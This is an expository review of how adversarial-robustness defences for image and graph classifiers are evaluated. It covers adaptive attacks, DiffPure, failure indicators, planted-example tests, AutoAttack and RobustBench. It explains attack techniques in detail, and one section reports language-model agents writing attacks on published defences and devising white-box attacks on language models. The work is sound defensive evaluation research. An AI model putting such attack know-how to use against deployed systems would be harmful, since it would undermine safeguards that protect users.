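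Tramèr and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong label. Each attack first made the classifier choose its target label and then raised only that label's detector score. Keeping the best of the nine lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Since the defence consists of ordinary networks with no sign of gradient masking, 11% is probably close to its true robust accuracy.

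k-Winners-Take-All needed a different way of searching. It sets all but the largest activations in a layer to zero, and a tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive. The output then jumps, and the gradient describes only the nearly flat stretch between two jumps. The designers had relied on transfer attacks and on gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does much better, so the new activations had made the network easier to fool.

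Anyone repeating this attack should compare losses, as SPSA does, because gradients from the flat stretches don't capture the jumps, no matter how many are averaged. The paper's main text describes comparing losses, but the formula in its appendix averages gradients.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure is a much more expensive defence to attack. It adds noise to the input to drown out any perturbation, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, the first stage is:

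x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a sets how much of the image is kept. If a is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels on the 0–255 scale, while a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6.

The noise hides the perturbation less well than a comparison at single values suggests, because the noise is independent at each value and the perturbation is a fixed pattern. Across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern has an L2 length of 7.6 × √3072, or about 421 levels, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 40 levels in the pattern's direction. Most of the pattern therefore survives the added noise, and the diffusion model has to remove it. An attacker with access to gradients can search for patterns that the model does not remove.

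Computing those gradients can take a lot of memory. If purification takes 100 steps, the gradient has to pass back through 100 runs of a large network. The standard method stores the intermediate values of every run, so a network that needs 1 gigabyte per run would need 100 gigabytes in total. A tester can save memory by storing only the image between steps and recomputing the rest. The DiffPure paper instead uses the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This needs little memory but can introduce numerical errors.

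DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, which makes the gradients random, so the attacker also needs EOT. An attack with 200 steps, 20 samples per step and 100 purification steps would run the diffusion model 400,000 times per image, not counting the backward passes. Testers have a strong incentive to cut these numbers, but doing so weakens the attack.

The 2022 DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method. The two re-tests cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found 46.8% with full gradients and expectation over transformation (EOT), and 16.8% with the randomness controlled.

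The fall from 71% to 46.8% means the original test was too weak, since the attacker could not predict the noise in either test. If the two re-tests are otherwise comparable, about 30 of the 46.8 points come from the unpredictable noise rather than from reliably removing the perturbation.

Unpredictability helps less if the attacker can try again. Suppose an altered image fools the defence on 20% of noise draws. If the attacker submits it ten times, there is an 89% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The defender could purify each submission 11 times and take a majority vote, which would cut the success rate per submission to about 1% but require 11 times as much computation. Robust accuracy for a random defence should therefore be reported with the number of submissions allowed and the number of noise draws used for each answer.

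Since the MEFA framework (2026), limited memory is no longer a good reason to rely on approximate gradients. Transfer attacks don't need DiffPure's gradients, and one of these attacks, OPS, evaded DiffPure on most images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, though at the larger budget of 16/255.

### The same pattern in graphs

Weak tests have also made defences for graph neural networks look more robust than they are. These models classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and links. For example, a model might predict the subject of each scientific paper in a collection linked by citations. An attacker can add or remove links, up to a limit called the budget.

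Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, 2022) sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven that covered the main approaches before running any experiments. Researchers had tested almost all such defences only with attacks computed on an undefended network.

One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. Its designers had noticed that a well-known attack adds links that this step removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues guided their attack with weights estimating how well each possible new link would survive the simplification. Links to nodes with many neighbours survived best. With 5% of the links changed, accuracy on one dataset fell to 9%. The first version of this attack took three days to develop, while the first version of an attack on another defence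 took half an hour.

Across the seven defences, measured robustness was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. In tests on the whole graph, robustness is measured as the defence's advantage in accuracy over a model that ignores the links, across a range of attack budgets. A 40% drop in robustness can therefore be a much smaller drop in accuracy. For example, if the model that ignores the links is right 60% of the time and an attack lowers the defended model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, accuracy falls by 8 points, but the advantage falls from 20 points to 12, which is a 40% drop.

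Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned each defence to make it more robust before comparing the attacks, so poor settings do not explain the result. However, most of their tests used two small datasets, and they left out adversarial training.

They also published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. When graphs were altered after training, SVD-GCN had robustness scores between 0.25 and 0.30 on those designed to attack the other models. An ordinary network scored 0.21 against its own strongest attack, so SVD-GCN would have looked better than no defence. The attack designed for SVD-GCN lowered its score to 0.02.

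### How much the attacker should know

These re-tests all assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and knows how the defence works. Supporters of this assumption cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that security must not depend on secrecy. Tramèr and colleagues add that stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence is easy, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak against others. They would move results against unaware attackers to an appendix.

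One objection is that real attackers seldom have access to a model's gradients. The malware author described by Suya and colleagues, for instance, cannot even send trial files to the classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks made without knowledge of the defence are relevant to security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. They also give this as a reason why publishing their own attacks should do little harm. Their 40% figure is therefore not an estimate of the damage real attackers would do.

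Part of the disagreement comes from conflating knowledge of the defence with access to gradients. Someone who has read the paper on a defence may know exactly how it works without having the deployed model's parameters. Access also varies with the application. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its gradients, while a user of a commercial service may see only a label. An evaluation should therefore assume the access an attacker would have in the setting where robustness is claimed.

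| Claim | Attacker to assume |
|---|---|
| Small changes do not fool this model | Has the parameters and designs the attack for this defence |
| This service resists outsiders who send up to 10,000 queries | Knows the design but not the parameters, and sends 10,000 queries |
| This filter stops the attack tools now in circulation | Uses those tools unchanged |

Only the first claim is about the model itself. The second depends on keeping the parameters secret and enforcing the query limit, and the third may become false as soon as someone adapts a tool to the filter. A company may reasonably care most about the second claim, but it should not present evidence for it as evidence for the first.

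A failed transfer attack is poor evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2020 that even the best transfer attacks typically succeeded less than half the time, so a completely vulnerable model could keep more than 50% accuracy in such a test.

### Automating the work

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also could not be applied directly to detectors. But AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model, whereas an agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

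Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether such agents can defeat published defences. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 sufficiently different image defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours of work, which left 46 papers and 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

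The agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return 1,000 altered images within the budget, and it succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. Anyone can check this automatically, without judging how the agent found its attack.

General-purpose coding agents did badly, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four stages. It gets the model running, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step and then extends this to a full attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 research implementations, got this far:

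| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 13 |
| Full attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had tried any attack. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The score therefore measures skill at handling old research code as well as designing attacks. The agents also struggled with the attacks themselves, and never found the right remedy when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

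Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18 of the 24 teaching versions, but only six or nine of the 51 research implementations (different parts of the paper give different figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated 13 of the 24 teaching versions. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than paying an expert for days of work.

A perfect agent might not score 100%. The benchmark includes adversarially trained networks such as TRADES, which classified 85% of images correctly without an attack and 57% under the best agent's attack. If TRADES's true robust accuracy is above 43%, which is plausible for good adversarial training, no attack on it can count as a success. A success also does not prove that the published defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

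Scores rose within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at a conference later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the teaching versions, while a combination of agents defeated 37% and 87%. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Agents have also begun to improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on the benchmarks used. The agents had a numerical score they could improve step by step. Robust accuracy provides a similar score for image defences, but only once the agent has the defence running correctly. Anyone can verify the altered images from a successful attack, but after a failed one the tester still has to find out whether the agent attacked the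 real defence.

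## Checking whether an attack failed for the wrong reasons

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Testers can check the attack by running it in cases where they already know what the result should be. If the result is different, the attack is faulty.

### Results that cannot be right

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of mistakes that had misled earlier tests of defences. The table shows the simplest checks.

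| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Removes the limit on the perturbation | Accuracy falls to 0% |
| Raises ε | The attack never succeeds less often |
| Takes many steps instead of one | The attack succeeds more often |
| Doubles the number of steps after convergence | The success rate stays the same |
| Runs a black-box attack | It succeeds less often than the white-box attack |
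| Adds random noise of the same size | It succeeds less often than any real attack |
| Fixes the random choices of a randomised defence | The attack succeeds |

With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any working attack should eventually succeed. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can make every image the same grey. A deterministic model then gives every image the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, should not exceed 10%.

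The attack that made a ballot classifier look safer at 16/255 than at 4/255 fails the second check. Mahmood and colleagues also saw this fault with a VGG-16 network. Reusing the images from the smaller budget at the larger one would have prevented it in both cases.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is more informative when done image by image. If a black-box attack fools the model on images where the white-box attack fails, the tester can study those images to find out what went wrong with the white-box attack. For tests with random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

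A 400-step PGD attack with a large budget defeated every compression defence in *Keep It Real* except Hyperprior, whose resistance exposed its masked gradients. *Keep It Real* also treats the other defences' failure at large budgets as a sign that their robustness at small budgets is genuine. This is weaker evidence, because a large ball may contain many adversarial examples, and an attack that finds one of them can still miss the only one in a small ball.

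Readers can sometimes apply these checks to a paper's own figures. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called SABRE, whose designers reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. They also reported 30% accuracy for PGD-based adversarial training at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure is above 90%. The low figure made their defence look better by comparison.

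Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not.

### Steps that cannot reach the limit

If a tester sets a budget of 8/255 but runs only five steps of 1/255 from the original image, the test measures robustness at 5/255 or less. Each value in the image can take at most 11 of the 17 permitted levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack can reach at most about one in 10⁵⁸¹ of the permitted images.

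The images it cannot reach include those that PGD normally finds. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a seven-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model left 86.9% of pixels at the limit. Having more pixels at the limit does not necessarily make an attack stronger, though. The paper's own attack, which does not use the sign function, succeeded more often with 70.6% of pixels there.

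Random starting points only partly correct the error. To reach +8 in five steps, a value must start at +3 or higher, which happens about 31% of the time if starting points are spread evenly between −8 and +8.

Doubling the number of steps would reveal the problem, because ten steps can reach the limit and accuracy would probably fall. But ten steps are still too few for a proper search, because a pixel value that starts at its original level can take only one step in the wrong direction and still reach +8. The tester should therefore keep doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of one level on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

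The best step size depends on the number of steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps and finds that ε/10 works best on average for L∞. With ε = 8/255, each step is 0.8 pixel levels, so 150 steps can move a pixel 120 levels in total, which leaves plenty of room to change direction.

Poorly chosen step sizes still weaken attacks in recent work. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers on tabular data instead of images, PGD with a step of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM on both datasets. It became stronger as the step grew, and overtook FGSM once the step reached 0.05. The comparison with FGSM showed that the original PGD settings were poor, but the cause is unclear. The paper suggests that clipping keeps PGD away from the edge of a small budget, but clipping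 puts any value that overshoots exactly at the edge.

### Warning signs during the search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six measurements that a program can take automatically while testing an attack.

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | A differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
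| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging over the randomness or over nearby points (EOT) |
| Silent success | The last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
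| Transfer failure | The image fools the model used to compute it but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

For incomplete optimisation, the program tracks the lowest loss found so far, since this version of the attack tries to reduce the loss. It then computes:

D = (lowest loss ten steps before the end − final lowest loss) / (total fall in the lowest loss)

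Suppose the lowest loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps, including a fall from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten. D is then 0.2/4, or 5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps.

Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. For example, an attack could find one at step 40, move away from it and return a harmless image at step 100. The tester would then count the attack as a success for the defence. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four attack libraries most widely used at the time.

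Pintor and colleagues recommend checking gradients and the stability of predictions on a few images before running the full attack. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and the checks have found no problem, the tester runs it again with no limit on the perturbation.

They tried this on more than 15 models, including two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords. The table shows the accuracy of seven image defences on 100 test images before and after the attack was fixed.

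| Defence | Main warnings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation | 77% | 1% |
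| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (detector) | Incomplete optimisation | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because they already knew the original tests were wrong, so the results show only that the indicators detect known mistakes. They considered two tests sound, and the indicators gave no warning for either, but two tests are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur.

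After the fixes, the attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two warnings, one for incomplete optimisation and one for failing even with no limit on the perturbation size. The warnings were probably correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that defence's accuracy to almost zero with a different attack.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked six leading robust models with two versions of APGD. On every model, both versions failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attacks can get stuck, but not how far accuracy would fall under a better attack, because the researchers did not design one for these models. One failure in ten images is also enough to trigger this warning, so an attack that gets stuck on only 5% of images would trigger it 40% of the time.

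### What a smooth attack path shows

A steadily rising loss suggests that an attack is working as intended, but it does not show how robust the model is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three versions of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
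|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At ε = 0.1, the average loss followed a similar curve on both adversarially trained models, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, because the models' robust accuracies differ by only about two percentage points at that ε. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is, but his comparison does not support this because he sets these curves against the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2.

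He also argues that the step at which each image is first misclassified clearly separates the models. That comparison has the same problem. At ε = 0.1, one model still correctly classifies about 85% of its originally correct images under attack, and the other 89%, so there is little difference in robustness to detect.

Durgule's results on gradient direction are more useful. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 on the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 on the model trained at ε = 0.2. A value of 1 means the direction stays the same. The two models had nearly equal robust accuracy at this budget, so stable gradients alone are a poor guide to robustness. Durgule used only PGD on one small network, and another attack might have found weaknesses that PGD missed in the model with less stable gradients.

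### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then check whether the attack finds one. In most of their experiments, the test works as follows for each image:

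1. Draw 999 random points inside the ε-ball and one at a corner, where every pixel value differs from the original by the full ε.
2. Pass the original image and all these points through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the corner point one label and everything else another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-label model.

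The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that spoils the gradients still does. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's outputs to match the original logits, because very large logits can break an attack.

They applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and required the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, though not exactly the same 11, so this result cannot be used to estimate how many published evaluations are flawed.

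The test did lead to two new breaks. In one, the original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. The code had let the model's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then succeeded every time on the planted examples, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

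The other newly broken defence was ML-LOO, a detector whose designers had tested it with an attack that didn't account for it. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. They first plant an example that the detector accepts. An attack that doesn't account for the detector might still find this example, especially if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified problem. They therefore run a second test, in which they plant an example that the detector rejects and the attack must find one that triggers an alarm. The original attack on ML-LOO scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the second. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

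Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack pushed images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test cannot reveal this flaw because the modified model labels every original image correctly. For the other defence, random search found adversarial examples more than 75% of the time, so the planted test was easy enough for a bad attack to pass.

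The test can also be too hard, as four attacks that had broken defences failed it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version, in which few points near the planted one count as adversarial, and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The tester should then compare the attack with random search. If random search does about as well, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

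### The same attack in different libraries

A tester may choose a good attack and still use a bad implementation of it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, and a selection of them on ImageNet. They limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Their program counts the passes and keeps the best image found, even if the attack returns a worse one.

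They score each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found for the same image:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. A* is the same area when the tester uses the best attack for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which those attacks reduce accuracy to zero.

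Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the smallest successful perturbations found by any attack measure 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels. Then ε₀ is 4, ρ is 1 and A* is 2.5. One attack needs 2, 2, 4 and 5 levels on the same images. Its area up to ε₀ is 3, so its score is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 67%. A test at a budget of 2 levels would not show the difference, because this attack alone fools the model on two images, as do all the attacks combined.

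The final score is an average over several models. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still finds smaller perturbations than any single attack does. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

Different versions of APGD gave very different results:

| Version of APGD | Dataset and norm | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% |
| ART library | CIFAR-10, L1 | 26% |
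| Original code | ImageNet, L∞ | 39.1% |
| AdvLib library | ImageNet, L∞ | 97% |

Cinà and colleagues trace the low ART score to a default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller budgets, so a tester with more computing time might see a smaller gap. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. The original version of an attack is therefore not always the best.

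They also report five programming errors. For example, one version of DeepFool fails on certain labels, and one version of an attack called FMN crashes while projecting the image. Poor default settings are harder to notice than a crash, because the attack runs normally and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

The follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), describes three recurring problems: inconsistent models and measures, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. It also describes an online leaderboard that can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones. A new attack can still lower the scores of existing attacks, because the scores depend on the best result found so far. The paper presents no new experiments.

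### After every check has passed

An attack can pass every check and still miss adversarial examples. It may converge smoothly, beat random noise and black-box attacks, and always succeed at large perturbation budgets, yet at a small budget stop at a point that isn't adversarial even though adversarial examples exist within that budget. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of faults but cannot prove that a program has none.

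An attack that finds 95% of planted examples may find a smaller share of real ones, which may be harder to reach. An optimality score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack did better, so it would not reveal a weakness that all the attacks shared.

A failed check does not prove that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to an error in a mathematical proof, which removes the reason to believe a theorem without showing that the theorem is false. The tester has to repair the attack and measure robust accuracy again.

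Carlini and colleagues believe independent re-tests would be valuable even if every defence paper followed their whole checklist. They therefore ask designers to publish the exact trained model they tested and its code, so that others can try attacks the designers did not think of.

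## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

A standard attack suite prevents some common testing mistakes, because the tester does not have to choose a step size, a loss or a number of restarts. AutoAttack, the most widely used suite for image classifiers, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Both are most reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, and can badly overestimate the robustness of defences that work in some other way.

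### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made two of the four attacks by repairing projected gradient descent (PGD). Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the ε-ball, and halves the step when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (16 or fewer of the 22 at the first checkpoint). It also halves the step size if the highest loss found has not improved since the last checkpoint and it did not halve the step size there. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, the step size starts at 16 levels and can shrink to a sixteenth of a level.

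Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask gradients, and PGD did best on these with the largest step size.

The first attack in the suite is APGD with cross-entropy, which can fail when a model's logits are very large. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

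DLR = −(zᵧ − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here zᵧ is the true label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the three largest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the true label's logit is 5. The loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so a defence cannot weaken this attack by scaling its logits.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with t as the target label:

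−(zᵧ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator is different because the simpler one would equal the numerator whenever the true label ranked first and the target third. The loss would then be −1 for every nearby image, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The formula needs at least four classes, so a tester cannot use it on a two-class model such as a detector.

The targeted version of the attack tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong label. Trying each target separately can lower robust accuracy considerably. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version.

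The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true label and the target as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation is within the budget. The fourth is Square, the random search that needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image therefore counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

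### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of the CIFAR-10 models. The budget is 0.031 for the model from Xiao et al. and 8/255 for the others.

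| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang et al. | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan et al. | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao et al. | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

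Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB left the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model at 79.28%, the same as without an attack, and the cross-entropy attack barely affected Pang and colleagues' model. APGD with DLR was the most dependable, and was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on any deterministic model.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can restore the correct label. For all nine models, robust accuracy was again lower than reported, and for seven of them it was lower by more than 10 points.

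They do not claim that AutoAttack is the strongest possible attack. They propose it as a "minimal test" for any new defence.

AutoAttack is less useful for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The weaker attacks spread the scores out, but a model that does well only against them is not robust at that perturbation budget. Using AutoAttack with a smaller budget would also have spread the scores out, while still testing the models against the stronger attack.

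### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard whose organisers run AutoAttack themselves, with white-box access to the models. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Separate rankings for common corruptions such as blur involve no attacker and use a score averaged over corruption types and severities.

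The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

| Excluded | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are mostly zero | Thermometer encoding | Attacks without gradients are weaker, and a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) is hard to standardise |
| Randomised models | Random resizing and padding | Averaging over the randomness (EOT) is not always enough, and the label can change between runs |
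| Models that run an optimisation loop for each input | Defense-GAN | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive |

Croce and colleagues argue that the defences excluded from their leaderboard usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every defence. Diffusion purification is randomised, so the leaderboard has no entries for it.

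AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. This happened with the model from Xiao and colleagues, where running Square 30 times instead of once lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, so outsiders can correct a score.

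### Leading scores and a possible ceiling

In June 2021, the best CIFAR-10 leaderboard entry kept 66.56% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. In 2025, *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, by Pan, Wu and colleagues, listed a network from Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71%. The leading ImageNet model in the paper, from Amini and colleagues, had 59.64% at 4/255.

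*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports that the CIFAR-10 leader was still the same in June 2026, while a vision transformer from Xu and colleagues had taken first place on ImageNet. Wang gives the ranks but not the official scores. RobustBench orders entries by robust accuracy, so the new ImageNet leader should have at least 59.64%.

The CIFAR-10 record took 300 million distinct training images, most of them synthetic, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

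Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computation. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, and that scaling alone is not a practical way to get much closer to that level.

They also asked people to label attacked images that had fooled their best model. From the answers, they estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture appears to show. An image that started as a cat may no longer look like one, so a model that stops calling it a cat has not clearly made a mistake.

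This challenges the leaderboard's assumption that the true label stays the same at the established budgets Croce and colleagues chose. If the real ceiling is 90% rather than 100%, the leading model is about 16 points below it, not 26. But the human study was small, so the 90% figure is a rough estimate.

### What the ranking does not measure

A model's high rank on a leaderboard applies only to the norm and perturbation budget used in the test. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which leading L∞-robust models failed when the attacker shifted or rotated the image, and evidence that increasing robustness in one norm can reduce it in another.

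Most of the evidence also comes from very small images. Pan and colleagues tested every usable L∞ model on RobustBench, and 90 of the 105 classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. High scores on these images do not guarantee the same robustness on normal-sized photographs.

RobustBench requires every entry to give each image one of the ordinary labels, so a classifier gets no credit for rejecting a suspicious image and sending it for human review. The score also doesn't measure how visible the perturbations are to people.

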